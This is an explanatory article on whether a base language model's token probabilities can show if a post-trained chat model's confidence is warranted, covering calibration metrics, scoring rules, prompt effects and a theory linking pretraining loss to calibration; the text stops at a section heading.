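# Base-model likelihood and chat-model confidence: can pretrained token probabilities show whether a tuned model's certainty is warranted?

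## Base models, chat models and the meanings of confidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The result is called a tuned model, or a chat model if it answers in conversation. The base and tuned models often assign different probabilities to the same answer. The tuned model is usually more certain, often more than its accuracy justifies, whereas the base model's probabilities tend to match how often its answers are right. Researchers have therefore tried to use the base model to check the tuned one. How well that can work depends partly on which measurement "confidence" refers to, since the word covers at least four.

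### How developers make a chat model

Software cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In Barolo's example, the text so far is "The study found that", and the model gives "participants" 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To produce a sentence, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

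Pretraining sets these probabilities. Over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, the training software compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Overconfidence raises the average loss. Suppose a passage has two possible continuations, and one of them occurs 60% of the time. A model that gives it 60% has an average loss of 0.67, and a model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.85.

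A base model continues text. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer, but it may also be a list of further questions, since documents contain both. Post-training turns this into the behaviour of an assistant, usually in stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining and only the text is different. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the stage as drawing out and formatting abilities more than adding new ones.
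- Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from human rankings to score responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.
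- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program, which might compare a number with the known solution or run a piece of code against tests. The developers of a coding model explain in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) that they preferred this method because a learned reward model adds noise, which could dominate the training signal.

Reinforcement learning has a different goal from the earlier stages. *Controllable AI* writes it as $\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $x$ is an output the model generates and $R$ is the reward. This objective doesn't require the model's probabilities to match frequencies. If one answer earns more reward than any other, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving that answer every time, although in practice developers usually limit how far training can change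 the model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material and a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger model, the work up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A base model is one that has not yet been post-trained, but the Olmo 3 base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-style text, and the same may be true of other recent base models.

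Researchers need access to both versions to compare them. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses several open models whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage, including a version of Olmo 3 that went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model with a public checkpoint for every major stage. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and some models with public weights, such as Qwen 3 32B, come without their base version. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fairly small open models.

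### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". There are four common ways to put a number on its confidence.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, it is simply the probability of that letter. For a longer answer to a question $x$, made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$, the model's probability is a product with one factor for each token,

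$$P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}),$$

which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers have to choose a scoring rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that this is the only kind of confidence that every such model has by construction. Its weakness is that it belongs to a wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" make the same claim and have separate probabilities.

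Semantic confidence deals with this by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, generate many answers to one question, use a second language model to reduce each to a short standard form, and count how often each form appears. If 70 answers out of 100 are Canberra, 25 are Sydney and 5 are Melbourne, the semantic confidence is 70%. The method takes a lot of computation because every question needs many answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, sampled ten answers per prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses.

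P(True) is the probability that a model calls a given answer true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of (A). This is also a token probability, but of a verdict on the answer rather than the answer itself. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved them, and on short-answer tasks, so did listing several of the model's other attempts at the question.

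Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its reply, for example "I am 90% sure". An early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained a model to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a line such as "Confidence: 19%". In a variant with words in place of numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as confidence levels than "low" and "high", so training can attach a level of certainty to a word regardless of its ordinary meaning. Newer studies often just ask the model for its confidence. For example, the prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests a number from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Ordinary words are harder to score because people interpret them differently. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand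 "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

Chatbot users normally see only stated confidence. The four kinds can differ widely for the same answer, and each also depends on the set-up. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five tuned models on four sets of questions and changed only the text that came before the answers. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence was better calibrated. A figure such as "73% confident" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence it is and what the prompt was.

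### Calibration, discrimination and temperature

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers rather than of a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong.

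The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and let three in each group be right.

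| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.15, and all of it comes from the 90% group.

If the model had given 60% to all ten answers, the ECE would have been zero. Müller and colleagues warn that when a model's scores fall in a narrow range near its average accuracy, the ECE looks good even though the scores no longer distinguish one answer from another. The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

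The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25. The ten answers above do worse, at 0.285, while reporting 60% for every answer would have scored 0.24. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true frequencies. The score also improves when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

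That ability is called discrimination. Its common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can have perfect discrimination and very poor calibration. Suppose it gives four answers, two right ones at 99% and 98% confidence and two wrong ones at 97% and 96%. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 97.5% and the accuracy is 50%, so with all four answers in one bin the ECE is 0.475. These scores are reliable for discarding the worst half of the answers, but they would badly mislead someone who took "97%" literally.

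Poor calibration of this sort is often easy to repair, because the numbers can change while the order stays the same. The standard tool is temperature, a number $T$ that divides the logits before softmax. In terms of probabilities, option $k$ goes from $p_k$ to

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With two options, a confidence of 99% at $T = 1$ falls to about 86% at $T = 2.5$. The top option stays on top, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature is the only linear adjustment with this property. To calibrate a model, researchers usually take questions with known answers and choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in pretraining. This technique, called temperature scaling, became popular through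 *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found it the simplest method and often the most effective. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed an RLHF model's calibration on three sets of questions by applying a temperature of 2.5. Temperature scaling needs known answers, though, and much of the interest in base models comes from the hope of doing without them.

### Truth, calibration and knowledge

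Suppose a tuned model is asked when a minor treaty was signed and answers "1742" with 99% token confidence. For the same question and under the same scoring rule, its base model gives "1742" a probability of 60%. Which number should we trust, and as a measure of what?

Both models' top answer for the treaty's date is 1742. The base model gives that year a probability of 60%, so no other year can have a higher one. The models' percentages differ by 39 points, but this gap concerns only how much trust the answer deserves. Checking the historical record would show whether the answer is true, but not which percentage was better, because even answers that deserve only 60% confidence are right more often than not.

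Deciding which percentage to trust requires checking many answers. One could collect a thousand answers to which the tuned model gives 99% and the base model 60%. If about 600 are right, the base model's figure is the one to use for answers of this kind. If about 990 are right, the certainty added by post-training is warranted, and if 800 are right, neither figure is accurate. The result may also hold only for similar questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and its predictions were well calibrated on trivia but often badly calibrated on arithmetic and programming. Developers rarely publish such checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

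Whether the model knows the date is a separate question. As Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) point out in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tests of factual knowledge have mostly counted right answers and ignored whether the model's confidence was reliable. But a model can get one answer, or a whole series, right by luck. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 picks one at random and is right about three times in four. A confidence of 75% would then be well calibrated, even if the model didn't know what a composite number is.

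High confidence can also reflect how famous the subject of a question is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence correlated more strongly with the fame of the person or thing in the question (0.32) than with whether the model had the fact right beforehand (0.25).

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires beyond true belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn five philosophical definitions into tests for language models, and whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition. A Llama 3 model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. It does not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires consistent beliefs, but it does under one that requires a true belief with a sound justification, because it could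 explain the classification correctly step by step. In their survey of 105 people, 54% of the philosophers said that current language models do not know things and 11% said that they do, while the computer scientists split almost evenly. The paper also mentions a proposal to tie knowledge to calibration by counting the probability from a well-calibrated model as the justification.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use a definition that is easier to measure, in which a model knows a fact to the degree that it scores right answers above plausible wrong ones. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or its internal activity. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three tuned models, and trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer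 above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Low probability is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and the base model's 60% for "1742" does not measure how well either model knows the date.

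## How to put the two confidences on one scale

The treaty example compared a tuned model's 99% with its base model's 60% as if both figures came from the same measurement. But each figure depends on how we combine the probabilities of several tokens, which wordings we count as the same answer, and what text we put before the answer. Any of these choices can shift the result by tens of percentage points, so a careless comparison may find a large gap between two models that hardly differ.

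### Scoring rules

Suppose the base model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their product, 0.243, is the probability that the model writes exactly this string, as long as the last token marks the end of the answer. Without an end marker, the probability of "New York" would include the probability of "New York City".

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use an average instead. The geometric mean, $(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$, gives 0.624 for the same three tokens. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes it as the typical choice. The arithmetic mean gives 0.70, and *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score a tuned model's answers with the base model.

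| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.243 | 0.624 | 0.700 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.794 | 0.833 |
| 0.01 once, 1 nine times | 0.010 | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| 0.9 ten times | 0.349 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Only the product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of that answer. If a question has two possible three-token answers, and the model gives each first token a probability of 0.5 and each later token a probability of 1, then each answer has a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean gives each answer 0.794 and the arithmetic mean gives 0.833, so the two answers add up to 1.59 or 1.67, although their probabilities can't total more than 1. An average of 0.8 is therefore not an 80% probability. Answers with that average may still be correct 80% of the time on some set of questions, but that has to be checked.

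Averages also hide uncertainty that is concentrated in a single token, as it usually seems to be. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) plotted a tuned Qwen model's uncertainty token by token. It was close to zero at most positions and peaked at a few, such as where the name in the answer begins. In the table's ten-token answer with one very unlikely token, the arithmetic mean probability is still 0.901.

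The worst mistake is to use different rules to combine the two models' token probabilities. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9 under both models, comparing the tuned model's geometric mean (0.90) with the base model's product (0.35) gives a gap of 0.55, even though the token probabilities are identical. For short answers, the product is the natural rule for both models, but it needs a correction for wording.

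### One answer, many wordings

In an invented example, two models are asked "Who composed *William Tell*?" The base model gives 0.35 to "Rossini", 0.20 to "Gioachino Rossini" and 0.15 to "The composer was Rossini". The tuned model, which nearly always answers in a full sentence, gives the last wording 0.97. Scoring only that sentence produces a gap of 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82. But the three wordings make the same claim, and their base probabilities add up to 0.70, which reduces the gap to 0.27. The tuned model may also put some of its remaining 0.03 on other ways of naming Rossini, so the true gap is between 0.27 and 0.30. Most of the apparent gap came from the tuned model concentrating its probability on one phrasing.

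Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem after the different strings, or surface forms, that compete for limited probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list, so little is left for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but a lower one if the first option is written as "U.S. of A.".

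"Surface Form Competition" proposes dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". This keeps an answer from scoring low just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probabilities reached 77.2%. The scoring rule can therefore change which answer ranks first, and no rule is best on every task. The method is also of little use for measuring the gap between the two models' confidences, because it produces a ratio rather than a probability. An answer that rises from 0.01 after the neutral phrase to 0.15 after the question scores 15, which cannot be compared directly with a confidence of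 97%.

A reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), measures the competition by subtracting the probability of each listed answer's exact string from the total probability of all its synonyms. For the full sentence about Rossini, this is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, the amount by which the first comparison overstated the gap. The paper also points out that competition can't change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the first option's lead over the second. Accuracy is then unaffected, but any probability that goes to a synonym still lowers the confidence score.

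If an answer has only a few known names, one can add up their probabilities. Yeom and colleagues do this for the first token of each accepted name. In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its probability is split mainly between "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). All its forms total 0.501, yet the model's top token is "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, with 0.312. This method needs a list of names for the answer, and a first token can be ambiguous, since "Adam" may lead to Adam Smith or Adam Levine.

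The more general remedy is to sample answers, group them by meaning and count each group, as for semantic confidence. The share of samples with a given meaning estimates the total probability of all its wordings, including any that nobody listed. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question. On factual questions, they also had a second model judge which of the shortened answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" fell into one group. Zollo and colleagues instead had a small model check whether each of two answers implied the other. In their calibration method, string matching did about as well as this check on short factual answers.

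If an answer's true share is 0.70, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.065, which is acceptable for an average over many questions but rough for a single one. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many models come with a lower recommended temperature, and Zollo and colleagues used 0.6 for the answers they scored. At 0.6, in a choice between two single-token answers, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.80 and 0.20. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling distorts the shares in a similar way.

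### The prompt

A base model needs a prompt that makes an answer the natural continuation. QSTN's *Guide*, a tutorial for a survey tool, gives the base version of a small Qwen3 model a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. When the prompt stopped after the options, the model continued with a remark about the percentage of people choosing each one. With "Answer: (" at the end of the prompt, it wrote "A".

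The tutorial also reports the probabilities of the four letters, which are 0.658, 0.227, 0.054 and 0.061. They add up to 1 because the software discards every other continuation and rescales these four. This is convenient but can mislead. Suppose a base model gives 0.30 to one answer, 0.10 to the other answers combined and 0.60 to continuations that don't answer the question. The likelihood of the first answer is 0.30 before rescaling and 0.75 after. Both figures are legitimate, but they need different labels, and a comparison has to treat the tuned model's refusals and evasions the same way as the base model's non-answers.

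The usual solution is a plain question-and-answer prompt with a few solved examples. Tan and colleagues begin with "Answer the question briefly", add five examples, and end with the new question and the word "Answer:". The examples show the base model that an answer should follow and how long it should be. Nakkiran and colleagues also use five examples, written in the style they want from the model, and give tuned models explicit format instructions.

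Chat models normally receive input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns with special markers. Some base models cannot handle this layout. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Gemma's own template. It gave usable replies when the template was changed to label the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model" and to include colons. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled its chat template without trouble. A base model can probably use a template only if it saw similar text in training. A low base likelihood inside a chat template may therefore reflect an unfamiliar layout rather than anything about the answer.

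An evaluator can give both models the same plain text or give each its own format. Using the same text isolates the effect of training, while using the chat template shows how the tuned model behaves for users. It is best to run the tuned model both ways. If the base likelihood is 0.70 and the tuned model's confidence is 0.80 with plain text and 0.97 with the chat template, the change of format accounts for 0.17 of the 0.27 difference between the base likelihood and the chat confidence. Kim and Kang's experiment, which changed only the text before the answers, suggests that such effects are often large.

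Even with identical prompts, the two models have different tasks. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) separates the distribution of completions, which estimates how a text would continue, from the distribution of responses, which should concentrate on the best guess. A model that responds well may give its best guess nearly every time, so the probability of that answer can exceed the chance that the answer is right. A common scale lets us compare how likely each model is to produce an answer, but the tuned model's 0.97 still doesn't mean it is right 97% of the time.

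### Text between the question and the answer

Tuned models often write a polite opening, a restatement of the question or a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the base model scores the answer after this text, the text has already led it towards that answer. Suppose the tuned model reasons about the treaty, concludes that the year must be 1742, and then writes "Final answer: 1742". Any competent base model will give the last "1742" a probability near 1, because it only has to copy the conclusion.

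Two different quantities are involved. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ the text in between. The base model's probability for the answer from the question alone is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r),$$

an average over every text the base model might have written before answering. Scoring the answer after the tuned model's reasoning gives $P(a \mid q, r)$ for one particular $r$, which the tuned model chose. If 60% of the base model's own lines of reasoning would end in 1742, and each one practically fixes the answer, then $P(a \mid q)$ is about 0.60 while $P(a \mid q, r)$ is about 0.99. The second figure would make the tuned model's certainty look well founded when the base model has in fact only followed its lead.

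Cutting out the reasoning creates the opposite problem, because a base model may be unable to find the result of a calculation without working through it. Zollo and colleagues tried both versions with five Qwen3 reasoning models and their base models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the tuned models got about 91% right on average. Base scores for the answer without the reasoning had a calibration error of 0.807 (in a variant of the ECE that squares the distances). With accuracy so high, most of those scores must have been far too low. Scoring the whole response, reasoning included, reduced the error to 0.401, but the AUROC was 0.385, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The share of the tuned model's own samples that agreed with the answer was a much better measure of confidence, with an error of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.795.

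A fairer comparison has the base model write its own reasoning many times and counts the final answers, though these counts may still not be a reliable reference. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step on the same kind of problem, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. The cleanest comparisons use questions that both models can answer immediately.

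### Asking about probabilities and reading them

A simpler idea is to ask a model how likely an answer is. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as reading the probabilities directly. Reading them means giving the model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Asking means quoting the same words in a question about which word is most likely to come next, then comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as replies. A model that answered the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

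They compared the methods on four tasks, which ranged from predicting a word to judging which of two sentences was better English. Reading the probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model a question. The two measurements correlated more weakly the further the task and the wording of the question were from plain word prediction. The six models were three small Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family, and the prompts contained no examples, so the result needed testing on newer systems.

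Later work supports the distinction between reading a model's probabilities and asking it, but finds that direct readings are not always more accurate. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that direct readings were consistent in both base and tuned models, while with most prompts, most models scored at or below chance. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. In their grammar test, models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked, and smaller ones were more accurate when read directly. Yet agreement between the two methods was low, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's replies also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model,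 such as one trained from a different random starting point. So although asking a large model may be a good way to get a right answer, it is a poor way to find out what probabilities the model assigns. Researchers still cite Hu and Levy's result as a reason to measure probabilities directly, for example in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026).

A tuned model's stated "97%" should not be subtracted from a base model's likelihood, because the result would mix the effect of post-training with the effect of asking a model for its confidence instead of reading it from token probabilities. Stated confidence can still be compared with accuracy or with the same model's sampled answers.

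### When the base model has already seen assistants

The comparison also requires that the base model reflects what the system was like before it became an assistant, and the Olmo 3 training data show that we can no longer safely assume this. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Many of the refusals from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 read like those of a chat model. A commenter on their post pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining.

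Refusals alone don't prove that a base model was trained on chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, though its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long explanations. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of requests when the prompt used a simple dialogue layout and 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. A base model can imitate an assistant because the prompt sets up that role, because its training data contained many examples of assistants, or both.

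A recent base model may already have some of the behaviors that post-training is supposed to add. A small gap between base and chat confidence could therefore mean that post-training changed little, or that part of the change happened before post-training. Older models such as LLaMA 1 and Pythia are a useful check, but they are also weaker, which could itself explain a difference between old and new pairs.

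Closed models can't be compared this way because their developers rarely offer the base version. Access to probabilities has narrowed as well. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of the last models that had offered them. Sampling still gives a semantic confidence for a closed chat model, but another company's base model can't replace the unavailable one because it was trained on different data.

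### A measurement protocol

For short factual questions and an open pair of models, the following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Use the exact base checkpoint from which the developer made the tuned model, and note what is known about instruction data or chat transcripts in its pretraining.
2. Put each question in a plain question-and-answer frame with about five examples, and give both models the same text. Run the tuned model a second time in its chat template and report that result separately.
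3. Ask for an immediate answer, and never let the base model see the tuned model's preamble or reasoning.
4. Draw at least 50 answers per question from each model, at a temperature of 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens. For lettered options, read the probabilities of the letters instead.
5. Group the answers by meaning with the same method for both models, check a sample of the groups by hand, and keep refusals and non-answers as a group of their own.
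6. Take the tuned model's most common answer and find its share in each set of samples. The difference is the gap. The base model's own favourite may be a different answer, and its share does not belong in this calculation.
7. Report the margin of error and the share of non-answers, then compare both models' figures with accuracy over the whole set of questions.

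## Why theory expects calibrated base models and overconfident tuned ones

Pretraining uses a loss that falls whenever a model corrects a systematic error in its confidence, so a well-trained base model should have few such errors left. Reward training usually scores whether an answer is right, regardless of the model's confidence. Under simple assumptions, it can raise an answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.99 without adding any knowledge. Both arguments rest on assumptions that may fail, and the pretraining argument is about matching text, which isn't always true.

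### How cross-entropy corrects overconfidence

Suppose a base model has 70% semantic confidence on each of a large set of questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues use these figures to explain why pretraining should remove such a mismatch. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the top answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the combined probability of the other answers from 0.30 to 0.40.

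On 60% of the questions, the text continues with the top answer, whose probability has shrunk by a seventh, so the pretraining loss (cross-entropy) rises by 0.154. On the other 40%, it continues with a different answer, whose probability has grown by a third, so the loss falls by 0.288. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the loss improves even though the model hasn't identified which of its answers were wrong.

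The same calculation works for any confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. If the model multiplies all wordings of its top answers by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and rescales, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\varepsilon) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon}\right) - a\,\varepsilon .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$, confidence minus accuracy, so a small step in the right direction lowers the loss whenever the two differ. If they are equal, the curve is at its minimum because it is convex, and no adjustment of this kind helps.

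### Calibration by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a general theory with a collapsing function, $B$, which assigns a category to each pair of question and reply. If $B$ groups replies by meaning, the model's semantic confidence is the total probability of the most probable category. A model is B-calibrated (strictly, "B-confidence-calibrated") if, across the questions where its top category has 70% probability, that category is correct 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. $B$ can also group replies by something other than meaning, and a model may be calibrated for one choice of $B$ but not another.

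The other half of the theory is local loss optimality. A model has this property for a given family of adjustments if none of them would lower its expected loss. Here, each adjustment is a rule that raises or lowers the probability of every string in the model's top category, based only on the model's confidence in that category. For example, a rule might reduce a confidence of 70% to 60% but leave a confidence of 40% unchanged.

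The paper's Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly B-calibrated on a set of data if and only if no rule in this family would lower its loss on the same data. The theorem holds for every model and every choice of $B$, and its proof uses the slope calculation above. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which a model is nearly B-calibrated if and only if these rules could barely lower its loss. The result extends to any other proper loss, such as the Brier score. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true frequencies.

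Showing that an actual model is calibrated takes two steps beyond Theorem 7, and Nakkiran and colleagues present both as conjectures with partial support.

One assumption is that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused. An earlier theorem about neural networks in general supports this. Roughly, the theorem is that if small networks can carry out a set of adjustments, the best-fitting network of a slightly larger size will gain nothing from them. Training practice also makes the assumption plausible, because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the number of errors and often train past that point, which may be why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

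The other conjecture is that the adjustments are easy to learn. This isn't obvious, because the rule applies to whole answers and the model writes one token at a time. In an invented example, a model is asked for the capital of France and has to reduce its total for Paris from 0.70 to 0.60. Two thirds of its replies that begin with "It" go on to name Paris. Each first token then needs its own factor, which depends on how likely a reply that starts this way is to end in Paris:

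| First token | Probability before | Chance that the reply names Paris | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.429 |
| It | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.305 |
| Rome | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |

After "It", the model has to adjust again and lower the probability of Paris from 0.667 to 0.563. The total probability of Paris is then 0.429 + 0.305 × 0.563, or 0.60. To get the first token right, the model must estimate which answer it will end up giving before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has these estimates at every point, a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities. The adjustment is therefore simple to represent, but they don't prove that training will find it.

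Their main claim combines all three steps. A base model should be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't need to know the right answer, so a researcher can test this condition without an answer key by sampling the model's answers and training a small add-on to predict them.

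### Three predictions

Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, because for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", a model can usually predict which answers it will give and how often. This condition doesn't depend on size or ability, so small and weak base models should be calibrated too, with lower confidence to match their lower accuracy. The wording of the answer shouldn't matter either.

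Reward training removes the theoretical reason to expect calibration. The link between calibration and loss holds for cross-entropy and other proper losses, so it covers pretraining and SFT but not RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The theory doesn't imply that reward-trained models must be miscalibrated, or in which direction, but it suggests that most miscalibration should arise after SFT. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues are less specific and attribute the break to "instruction-tuning procedures".

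Step-by-step reasoning should break calibration even in base models. On a hard math problem, a model can't predict its final answer until it has done the work, so it can't adjust its confidence at the first token. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy may therefore survive pretraining.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested all three predictions, and their results mostly agree with the theory. But without a guarantee of calibration, a tuned model could be either overconfident or underconfident, so explaining why it should be overconfident requires looking at what reward training optimizes.

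### What reward training does to probabilities

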